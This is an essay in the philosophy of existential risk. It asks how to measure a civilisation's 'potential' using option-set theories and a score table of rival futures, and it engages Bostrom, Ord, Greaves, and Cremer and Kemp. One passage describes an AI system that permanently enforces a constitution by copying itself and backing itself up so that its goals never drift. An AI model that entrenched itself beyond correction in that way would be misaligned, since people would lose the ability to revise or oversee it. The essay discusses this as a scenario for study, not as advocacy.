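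The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought suggests that some people would now settle for a comfortable life, which a rich civilisation could provide with a tiny share of its resources. Once they have it, they may start to want galaxies, and each further galaxy may matter to them as much as the last. An early bargain could therefore satisfy more of the parties, but it would bind people who had no part in making it.

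## Measuring the range of options instead of the best outcome

People today could also let their descendants choose among several futures instead of choosing one for them. On this approach, a civilisation's potential is the set of futures still open to it, and nobody has to decide which is best. Ord says that the possible futures determine our potential, but he doesn't say how. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, reads him as defining potential by the set itself. By this definition, a civilisation that can still reach the quiet Earth (A), the settled galaxy (B) or the society designed for contentment (C) has more potential than one that can reach only A and B, whatever anyone thinks of C.

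Bostrom's reason to care about the range of options is that we may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best ends we could pursue. If so, there is great "option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He hopes that later people will have far more technology and resources and better ways of cooperating across the world, which would give them more options, as well as much better judgement for choosing among them.

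His proposal therefore concerns the choosers as well as their options. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. No set of options could be larger, yet humanity might still wish for a future that looks wonderful and turns out to be dismal. Measuring only the range of options would not reveal that danger. But range is probably easier to measure than wisdom, and economists have tried several ways of measuring it.

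### Counting futures

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) describes a graduate called Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. If she becomes an engineer, her job is the same whether she chose it from many careers or had no alternative. But she seems to have had more freedom in the first case, and the simplest way to measure the difference is to count the careers open to her.

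Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that we have to count options if we accept three conditions:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

We can see why by comparing A and B with C and the mixed future M from the last section. Having only A offers as much freedom as having only C, so if we add B to both, A and B offer as much as B and C. Having only B offers as much as having only M, so if we add C to both, B and C offer as much as C and M. So A and B offer as much as C and M. The same reasoning works for any two pairs, and then for larger sets, so only the number of options matters.

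Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. Suppose the galaxy could be settled in ten ways that differ only in which star hosts the capital. Together with A and C, that gives the civilisation twelve possible futures. By this principle, losing both A and C would remove a sixth of its potential, since ten futures would remain, while merely fixing the location of the capital would remove three-quarters, since only three would remain.

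Foster traces the trouble to the condition that all single options offer equal freedom. He weakens the other two conditions, requiring only that adding an option never reduces freedom and that adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order. Even then, we can only count the options, count them up to some limit, or treat all sets as equal. He thinks this makes sense if we know only how many options there are, but we usually know more. Amartya Sen objected that someone who wants to walk home is not equally free if she may only hop there on one leg. The condition is even less plausible for a civilisation, because it implies that one locked into permanent dictatorship has as much potential as one guaranteed a quiet Earth.

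We could count kinds of future instead, and treat the ten capitals as one. But then we have to decide that the location of a capital doesn't matter and that the survival of forests does, which is the kind of judgement we meant to avoid by counting.

### Whether options are just physical states

In a forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper on existential hope, one commenter considered defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available, an idea they credited to Daniel Dewey, but thought the definition "kind of doomed". If we try to count options objectively, the commenter argued, we may end up counting particles, their arrangements, or units of energy, which would measure "something we don't care about anymore".

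The commenter seems right about a strict count. A cloud of gas can take an enormous number of arrangements, and nobody would care which one it took. But physical quantities matter indirectly, since a civilisation with more energy can usually do more of whatever it turns out to want. Bostrom uses this in his idea of technological maturity, a level of capability that a civilisation can reach without using every technology, provided it could develop and use the others quickly and easily if it decided to.

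Capability is a more useful measure than the number of particles, and using it doesn't require naming a best future. But a dictator could have mature technology too. To explain what would be wrong with such a future, Bostrom needs his category of flawed realisation, which depends on a value judgement.

### Flexibility for unknown tastes

We can take values into account without choosing between them. Suppose you have to book a restaurant today and don't know whether you will want fish or meat tomorrow. You would probably prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only meat. The economist Tjalling Koopmans discussed this preference for flexibility in 1964, and Kreps (1979) formalised it in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*.

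Kreps considers someone who never prefers a set of options to a larger set that contains it. If adding certain options to a set would not improve it for her, adding them to a larger set that contains it would not either. Kreps proves that she chooses between sets as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. It is as if she scored the best option in each set under each taste she might have, then averaged the scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each taste is. Foster explains that Kenneth Arrow later proposed the same kind of average as a measure of freedom.

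We can apply this to the score table by treating the four groups of judges as four possible tastes and giving them equal weight. With all three futures open, people today would choose B (70), and the people of A, B and C would each choose their own future (60, 65 and 95). The average score is 72.5.

| Futures still open | People today | A's people | B's people | C's people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
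| A, B and C | 70 | 60 | 65 | 95 | 72.5 |
| B and C | 70 | 30 | 65 | 95 | 65 |
| A and C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 95 | 61.25 |
| A and B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 53.75 |
| A only | 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 42.5 |
| B only | 70 | 20 | 65 | 10 | 41.25 |
| C only | 10 | 30 | 5 | 95 | 35 |

This measure falls whenever the civilisation loses one of the three futures, and we can use it without knowing which judge is right. It also handles trivial variants fairly well. If B's people would give 66 to a galaxy with a better-placed capital, including that version raises the measure by only a quarter of a point. The dictatorship adds nothing because nobody in the table would choose it.

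Losing C lowers the score by 18.75 points, compared with 11.25 for B and 7.5 for A. C matters most to the score, although people today like it least, because C's people see so little good in the alternatives. A government that took this measure seriously would work harder to keep C possible than to keep the galaxy possible, and I doubt that many voters would approve.

People who judge every future by one standard, and don't doubt it, can also want to keep several futures open as insurance against bad luck. Suppose we use only the scores that people today give, and each future has an independent 50% chance of proving impossible. If they have prepared only for B, their expected score is 35. If they have prepared for all three, it is 48.75, because they can fall back on A if B fails, and on C if A fails too.

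### Learning before choosing

The figure of 72.5 assumes that people learn which taste is right before they choose a future. If they have to choose first, the best they can do is pick the future with the highest average score, which is A with 42.5. Having all three futures open is then worth no more than having A alone, so the other 30 points come entirely from learning before choosing.

Foster discusses why this order matters, using Sen's example of a safe option that is nobody's favourite. M is the safe option here, with scores of 60, 50, 60 and 80. If people learn first, M adds nothing to the set, because every judge prefers one of the other futures. If they must choose first, M is the best choice and raises the value of the set from 42.5 to 62.5. People can therefore safely neglect M if they expect to settle the question of value before they have to act, but should take great care to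 keep it available if they don't.

Whether they can learn in time depends partly on what the rows stand for. If the rows are rival theories of what is good, reflection might show which is correct while A, B and C are all still possible, as Bostrom hopes. But if the rows are the tastes that each future would give its own people, nobody will have the tastes of C's people until C exists, and by then it is too late to choose. Kreps's formula therefore suits uncertainty about value much better than it suits futures that shape the values of the people who will judge them.

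### Weights and scales

The average needs a common scale, just as the assembly's total did. If we halve all the scores of C's people, the average for the set of A and C drops from 61.25 to about 49.4, while the average for the set of A and B drops from 53.75 to 51.25, so losing B is now worse than losing C.

We can't work out the right scale from people's choices about which futures to keep open. If we multiply a taste's scores by ten and divide its weight by ten, each set keeps the same value, apart from a constant factor if we rescale the weights to add up to one. So an assembly that works hard to save C may think that C's people are probably right, or it may think this unlikely but believe that a great deal is at stake if they are. Sadowski, an economist who works on Kreps's model, points out that it is natural to read the formula's weights as beliefs, but that choices between sets don't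 determine those beliefs.

Economists have partly solved this problem by observing more choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose among a richer range of sets and so obtain uniqueness results that Kreps could not. Ahn and Sarver (2013) also use the choices people later make from those sets. If we know both which sets someone picks and how often she then chooses each option, we can identify how probable each of her tastes is and how much it matters to her.

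A diner may visit restaurants hundreds of times, but a civilisation makes its largest choices once, so nobody can observe how often it would choose the galaxy. Even from a perfect record, we would learn only how much the assembly cares about each taste, not how strongly C's people feel. We need to know how strongly they feel before we can count their 95 for more than a 65 from B's people.

### What everyone can agree on about sets

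We could do without weights and common scales by calling one set better than another only when every judge agrees. Foster gives the example of Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some nights she wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and on others she wants the reverse, so she ranks the four films available in opposite orders depending on her mood. But even though her preference between any two individual films changes with her mood, she would always rather choose between the film with the most dancing and the one with the most fighting than between the two in the middle.

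The judges in the score table can agree in the same way. They would all rather be able to choose from A, B and C than be left with M alone, because each judge scores at least one of those three futures higher than M (their top scores are 70, 60, 65 and 95, against 60, 50, 60 and 80 for M). They agree on this even though none of the three is better than M for every judge, or worse than M for every judge.

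However, this kind of agreement is enough only to detect some losses of potential, not to tell whether most of it has gone. Everyone can agree that losing C is no improvement, but not on whether it is worse than losing A, because A's people would rather lose C and C's people would rather lose A.

### The preferences of reasonable people

We also have to decide whose tastes to include. Suppose we add a fifth judge, a zealot who gives the dictatorship 100 and everything else 0. With equal weights, making the dictatorship permanently impossible would lower the civilisation's potential from 78 to 58, a loss of about a quarter. This is Maheshwari's worry about terrible futures again, since an option that nobody should want becomes valuable once we count somebody who wants it.

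Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 judging opportunities by the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position, and Sugden developed the idea in 1998. They call an option significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set. A choice between a good apple and a rotten one hardly exercises anyone's judgement, so the rotten apple adds nothing to the chooser's opportunities.

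They prove that this idea conflicts with one of the conditions behind counting. Suppose every reasonable person prefers A to the dictatorship. If only the dictatorship is possible, adding A increases people's freedom. If only A is possible, adding the dictatorship makes no difference. Having both therefore offers more freedom than the dictatorship alone but the same amount as A alone, so A alone offers more than the dictatorship alone. This contradicts the condition that all single options offer the same freedom. Someone who cares about freedom for its own sake may hesitate to give up that condition, because a person with one option has no choice, however good the option is. But the condition is easy to give up when defining potential.

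Jones and Sugden take the list of reasonable preferences as given, so their proposal excludes the zealot only if we have already decided that he is unreasonable. C's people are a harder case, because we have to decide whether people can be reasonable when somebody designed their temperament to approve of their society. If we leave them off the list, the average over the other three groups is 65 whether or not C is possible, so C goes from being the most valuable of the three options to having no value.

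### When later people undo the choice

Kreps's formula implies that an extra option never does harm, because a single chooser with a known taste can ignore it. But a civilisation has many choosers who act at different times. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) shows how Kreps's reasoning can fail even for one person.

His character Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. Joe likes risk when unhappy and dislikes it when happy, and he can't predict his moods. He is unhappy now, so he buys the ticket. If he is happy later, he sells it and has lost £2 for nothing.

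| What Joe may do | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Buy but not sell | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the weights are equal, Joe is worst off when he has the most options. Sugden shows that no other weights would make having the most options the best arrangement. A civilisation might waste its efforts in the same way if one generation built starships and the next scrapped them. A new option could also lead to something worse than waste, as in Bostrom's example of a discovery that allows any of a large number of people to cause immense destruction. Somebody would eventually take that option.

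Sugden nevertheless thinks that Joe can reasonably value being free to buy and sell. Joe wanted the ticket when he bought it and wanted to be rid of it when he sold it, and he needn't disown either decision. To make this precise, Sugden calls one set of options at least as good as another if, for every option in the second, the first has one that is at least as good according to all of Joe's potential preferences. When he applies this rule to successive choices, the freedom to buy and sell ranks highest.

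This argument is quite persuasive for lottery tickets but less so for starships, because Joe can look back on both decisions as his own, whereas the people who built the ships may be dead when their grandchildren scrap them. Sugden also allows for exceptions. For example, someone who enjoys a drink might support a law that stops him making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. Choosing a civilisation's future has longer-term consequences than any of these decisions, so it may well be an exception too.

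Roberto Fumagalli, of King's College London, doubts the broader strategy of replacing preferences with opportunities, arguing that opportunities are no more reliable or informative as a basis for judging people's welfare. This seems true of potential too, at least whenever we use somebody's preferences to decide which opportunities matter.

### Potential that nobody uses

A civilisation could keep A, B and C possible for a million years, score 72.5 throughout and then die out without reaching any of them, just as a person who kept every career open until retirement would never have had one. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation includes unconsummated realisation, in which humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use.

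Delay can also destroy the options it is meant to protect. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it crashes when the fuel runs out. It has to burn fuel faster to reach space, where it could coast for a very long time.

But a civilisation that uses its potential seems to lose much of it. If it settles on A for good, its score falls from 72.5 to 42.5, a loss of 41%. Settling on B lowers the score by 43%, and settling on C lowers it by 52%. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of most of a civilisation's potential, settling on C would count as one, even if everyone had agreed after long reflection that C was best.

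One possible reply is that options have no value apart from their use in Kreps's formula, since the 72.5 is an average of what people could get by eventually choosing well. Suppose people learn, before they choose, that B's people are right. They should then give all the weight to the row for B's people, where the value is 65 whether all three futures are open or only B is left, so giving up A and C loses no value.

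This works if one of the four rows could turn out to be more correct than the others. If they are just different tastes, no discovery can justify giving all the weight to one of them. We could let the weight pass to whichever people come to exist, but then settling on A, B or C would appear to lose no potential, because each one's people like it best. If we keep the equal weights instead, the civilisation loses at least 41% of its potential whichever of the three it chooses, and it can avoid that loss only by never choosing one of them.

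## Deciding whether potential has been lost or realised

Suppose the founders of C, the society designed for contentment, write its way of life into a constitution that nobody can repeal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how this could happen. An AI system enforcing the constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original, so that its goals never drifted. The civilisation could then never become the quiet Earth (A) or the settled galaxy (B).

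### Closing A and B

The next table shows how potential changes under most of the definitions discussed so far. The expected values use the original chances before the event (30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C) and treat C as certain after it.

| Standard | Change in the best open future | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People today | −86% | −81% |
| A's people | −50% | −12% |
| B's people | −92% | −89% |
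| C's people | none | +217% |
| Each future scored by its own people | none | +37% |
| Average of all four judges | −18% | −13% |
| Average pleasure | none | +48% |
| Total pleasure | −98% | −96% |
| Objective list, added | −38% | −32% |
| Objective list, balanced | −51% | −43% |

By their own scores, C's people would have to call the constitution an existential eucatastrophe, since it more than triples the expected value of the future. Reflection does little to resolve their disagreement with everyone else. In the two-row table of reflective judges, the value of the best open future still falls by 86% for everyone except C's people, for whom it still doesn't fall. The inhabitants' standard gives no answer if we discount the preferences of C's people. Measuring the range of options does give an answer, since a simple count of futures falls by two-thirds and Kreps's average falls by 52%.

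We also have to decide how large a loss makes a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that the threshold could be 90% of the future's expected value, but thinks 50% would be reasonable too. If we measure the loss against the best open future, a 50% threshold makes the constitution a catastrophe by the standards of people today, B's people, the total hedonist and, only just, the balanced list. At 90%, it is a catastrophe only for B's people and the total hedonist. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* he says that the greater part of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining. A's people would still have half of theirs. The post would class a loss like that as a "non-existential trajectory change", though it adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

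All these figures compare C with the civilisation's earlier prospects. We could instead compare it with what would have happened without the constitution, though nobody could be sure what that was. Greaves considers this approach reasonable but uncommon. For people today, the loss is then 60 points if the civilisation would otherwise have settled the galaxy, 40 if it would have stayed on a quiet Earth, and nothing if it would have reached C anyway.

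A historian in C has a further difficulty because she already knows about the constitution, so on her evidence it makes no difference to the expected value of the future. Greaves discusses the same problem for somebody who asks in 2023 about a permanent dictatorship that everyone has known about since 2010. She suggests that one answer is to use the evidence available before the takeover. C's historian can likewise use the evidence available before the constitution, but she still has to choose whose scores to use. She will find a loss of 81% with the scores of people today and a gain of 217% with her own.

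### Agreeing on the event or on how bad it is

Greaves points out in a footnote that people with different values may agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree about how bad existential catastrophes are but disagree about which events qualify. If we define a catastrophe by its effect on the scores, the dispute over C is about which events qualify. Both sides think it would be terrible to lose most of humanity's potential, but they disagree about whether the constitution did that.

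A definition with no evaluative terms would reverse this. Suppose we defined an existential catastrophe as any event that prevented humans from ever settling another star. C's people could read their constitution, agree that an existential catastrophe had taken place, and still be glad that it had.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might have some advantages, partly because scientists in some settings avoid evaluative language. She isn't convinced, because scientists can study a particular danger, such as lock-in through AI, without defining the general concept descriptively. She also doesn't think that either descriptive or evaluative disagreements are clearly easier to discuss. She adds that the only purely descriptive definitions offered so far cover only extinction, so they leave out permanent dictatorships.

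Her doubts seem justified, because whoever writes the description will choose it by their own values. The definition about settling stars would make A a catastrophe too, and A's people would want a definition on which the catastrophe begins when the first starship leaves. But a shared description can still help people who disagree about C work out together whether the constitution would hold and how likely its founders are to succeed. They can ask whether an event would close off A and B without deciding whether to call it a catastrophe.

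Greaves is more favourable to adding a descriptive condition to an evaluative definition. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than we should expect to live after 2200, all in unrelieved torture. Then the sadist dies and history continues as before. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, although the civilisation's later prospects are unharmed. Requiring the loss to be permanent would exclude such cases and keep attention on the dangers people actually fear. But this narrower definition would leave out what most worries someone who fears a brief horror more than lasting mediocrity.

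### A catastrophe for Christians alone

When Cotton-Barratt and Ord presented their definition on a forum, a reader objected that everything depended on the word "value". For Christians, the reader said, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. Another reader agreed that it might be a catastrophe for somebody else, though not for him. The first reader thought this conceded too much, because extinction happens or doesn't happen whatever anyone believes, whereas expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder".

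Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied that they had specified objective probabilities so that a discovery couldn't itself be the catastrophe, but that value was "deliberately subjective". Objective probabilities deal with the example, because if there never was a heaven, Christians who find out lose only their hope of one. But the objection still applies if we replace the proof with an event that changes the future, such as a regime that ends Christian worship for ever. Another reader gave the example of a future in which all the remaining humans hold values dramatically different from one's own. That difference in values is much of what people today dislike about C.

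The values people profess may also differ from the ones they live by. One reader recalled a college roommate who said he wanted to reach heaven as soon as possible but believed suicide was a mortal sin, so he walked dark roads at night in dark clothes. Most Christians are about as careful with their lives as anyone else, which the reader took to mean that their real values are much like those of humanists. Someone else pointed out that Catholics also regard deliberate recklessness as a sin, so a careful Catholic may be acting on her religion.

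An event can therefore be an existential catastrophe by Christian standards but not by others. However, calling it a catastrophe by one standard does little to persuade people who hold a different one.

### Potential that is still there

Now suppose nobody writes the constitution, and the civilisation settles the galaxy. By the scores of people today and of B's people, it has reached 100% of the best future open to it. By the scores of A's people it has reached 33% (20 out of 60), and by those of C's people 11% (10 out of 95). If settlement also rules out A and C for good, it fulfils the civilisation's potential by the scores of the first two groups but destroys most of it by the scores of the other two.

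A civilisation could also avoid extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realise its potential. Michael Dickens calls such a future disappointing in *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*. In his main example, which extends present trends, the population settles at around 10 billion, everyone is rich by today's standards and somewhat happier, nobody moves to another planet, and people go on ignoring the suffering of wild animals.

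Dickens acknowledges that each disappointment depends on a disputed premise. Staying in the solar system is a great loss only if it is good to create happy people and each additional one matters as much as the last. On that view, if a settled galaxy would hold a trillion times as many happy lives as Earth, raising the chance of settling it rather than staying on Earth by one in a billion is worth more than removing a one-in-three chance of extinction when the survivors would only stay on Earth. A's people would reject the premise, so they wouldn't be disappointed. Continued animal suffering is a disappointment on a different premise, that animals matter, which people can accept whether or not they think it is good to create more happy lives.

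People can mostly only guess how likely such futures are. Dickens asked members of a Facebook group for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, and got 12 replies. On average, they gave humanity a 19% chance of achieving its long-term potential and a 39% chance of surviving without dystopia but never achieving it, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophes. Answers to each question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. Ord guessed that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving "something close to the best future open to us". Dickens notes that Ord must either think disappointing futures are very unlikely or count them as catastrophes.

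Whether we should count them depends on whether the civilisation could still have done better. If a civilisation keeps A, B and C possible but never chooses one, the best future open to it stays at 70 by today's standard, while its expected value falls as it becomes clear that nobody will act. We therefore can't tell from expected value alone whether a civilisation is unable to do better or just won't.

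C can be either kind, depending on how the founders make it last. The constitution would close off A and B. Without it, C's people might maintain a fleet of working starships but never want to board one, because they have adapted so completely to their life. On the best-future measure, their potential would be intact but unused. People today would probably see little difference between the two versions, and Ord might not either. His examples of a "desired dystopia" include a world that locks in one fundamentalist religion, and he compares locking in our present state with parents deciding not to educate a child, who feels no immediate harm but may suffer a permanent loss.

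### Reaching, doing or being able

People use the word "potential" as loosely about civilisations as they do about individuals. When we say that a pianist fulfilled her potential, we might mean that she once reached a certain level, that she played well for forty years, or that she was always able to play whatever she liked.

If fulfilling potential means reaching a state, such as having settled the galaxy, a civilisation could die out immediately after reaching it and still have fulfilled its potential completely. That is hard to accept, because most of the value of a settled galaxy presumably lies in what people do there afterwards.

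If fulfilment is a process, it takes as long as the history being scored. Suppose that B's 70 points accumulate evenly over a billion years and the galactic civilisation collapses after 100 million. It has then realised 7 points, or 10% of its potential by today's standard, however good it was. This reading fits the score table best, since each number represents a whole course of history. But it also means nobody living in B can say that the civilisation has fulfilled its potential, only that it is on the way. Ord's remark that extinction wouldn't be a catastrophe if it came after we had fulfilled our potential also makes sense on this reading, provided that the process can be completed before extinction.

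The idea of a lasting capacity is closest to Bostrom's technological maturity. On Cremer and Kemp's reading in *Democratising Risk* (2024), his list of existential catastrophes counts any future as a failure unless civilisation reaches stable maturity and keeps it for as long as physics allows. This reading might suit a civilisation whose values keep changing, because each generation could use the capacity for its own ends. But a capacity can last forever unused, as in Bostrom's unconsummated realisation. To exclude that case, we again need a standard for good use and a period over which to apply it.

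### Futures that are neither near-best nor worthless

Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that focusing on this alone makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, and nothing we do could lead to a future in between.

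Surviving civilisations might end up about equally good for two reasons. The first is that any fairly good civilisation might drift towards the best one over time. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it. The second is that value might have an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hellish future ten times as large looks about ten times as bad, so futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are.

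The remaining argument is that the best use of a star's energy might be a thousand times better than any ordinary use, so a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing. Forethought is undecided about this. In its favour, more than half of the respondents to one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten perfect years and otherwise ten years of no value. Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the galaxy between them. If the group that uses its stars best gets 30% of them, the future will have roughly 30% of the value it could have had.

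The score table shows that judges can disagree even about whether any futures fall between the near-best and the poor ones. People today give the three futures 10, 50 and 70, which are spread out, as Forethought expects. C's people give them 10, 20 and 95, which is much closer to a division between a near-best future and the rest. On total pleasure the scores are 0.12, 1.8 and 100, and the division is almost perfect.

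Sorting the futures into two groups would lead people today to overlook an improvement that matters to them. If they treat A and B as equally "OK", they have no reason under maxipok to make B more likely at A's expense. Yet moving ten percentage points of probability from A to B would raise their expected value by 2, as much as moving five points from C to A.

Forethought would have people work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, such as how to divide up space or what rights to give digital beings. This rule covers much that maxipok leaves out, but it requires far more agreement about values. All four groups of judges can place the permanent dictatorship among the bad outcomes, but they couldn't agree on whether a treaty that made it easier to settle space would raise or lower the value of the future. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule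 of thumb at best, so to refute it a critic has to show that people would usually do better with another rule, not just that maxipok sometimes fails.

### Terms that take sides

Some critics think the field's vocabulary builds in too many assumptions. Arepo objects that "existential catastrophe" covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies but never spreads further. So if everybody came to reject the total view of population ethics, and therefore saw no need to fill the universe with people, their change of mind would be an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the total view but still finds the term "needlessly biasing".

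"Existential risk" also sounds like "extinction risk". In a forum comment, MacAskill corrects a writer who inferred an 80% chance of survival from an assumed 20% existential risk. The inference is wrong because humans can survive an existential catastrophe, as everyone in C does. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists make the same mistake with Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

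This confusion may matter more now. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that longtermists, who give priority to the very long-term future, have shifted their focus towards dangers from AI that don't involve extinction, without much discussion of why. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree much more about which future the survivors should have.

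### Who decides

Cremer and Kemp treat this as a question of political power. They argue that the usual definitions come from a "techno-utopian approach" with three commitments: transhumanism, which finds value in exploring forms of life beyond the human; total utilitarianism; and strong longtermism, on which concern for the far future should sometimes determine what we do now. They point out that, on Bostrom's definition, people who lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, more or less as in A, would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone.

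Cremer and Kemp's evidence that most people don't share these values is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from millionaires and billionaires. In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer adds that she and Kemp lost friends and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their paper and whether it would cost them funding.

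These figures give more information about who holds the views than about who rejects them. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many members of the public would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. In the studies they cite, people's answers about whether they value adding future lives varied with the context and the wording. Cremer and Kemp also grant that an unrepresentative view may be correct.

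Ord can reply that his definition names no values and leaves them to the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that his book still dwells on settling space, and that it counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe without explaining why people who care most about virtue or equality should agree. They prefer Bostrom's explicit wording in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them. They also object that we can't protect our potential before we know what it is.

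That last objection doesn't apply to every danger. As Cremer and Kemp concede, an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, so we can try to prevent one without first choosing between them. But people today can't decide whether to allow C's constitution without choosing between values before the long reflection has begun. If they forbid it, they protect A and B but may put C out of reach, and if they allow it, they lose A and B.

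Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science from the ethics. Scientists would study how likely various disasters are, philosophers would study whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good, and assemblies of ordinary citizens would decide which risks to take. They cite models in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a less diverse group whose members are individually better at solving them. These models are a good reason to consult widely about whether C's constitution would hold, since that question has a right answer, but a weaker reason to expect an assembly to find out whether C is better than B, unless that question has one too.

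A wider vote would still use only today's standard. If citizens voted by the scores in the top row of the table, they would choose the galaxy, the kind of future that Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of favouring. Real citizens might well choose something closer to A. Either result would give a government a better claim to act than the opinion of a few researchers and their donors. But C's people would have no more reason to let that result define their civilisation's potential than we have to let a vote held in England in 1700 define ours, even if every adult had taken part.
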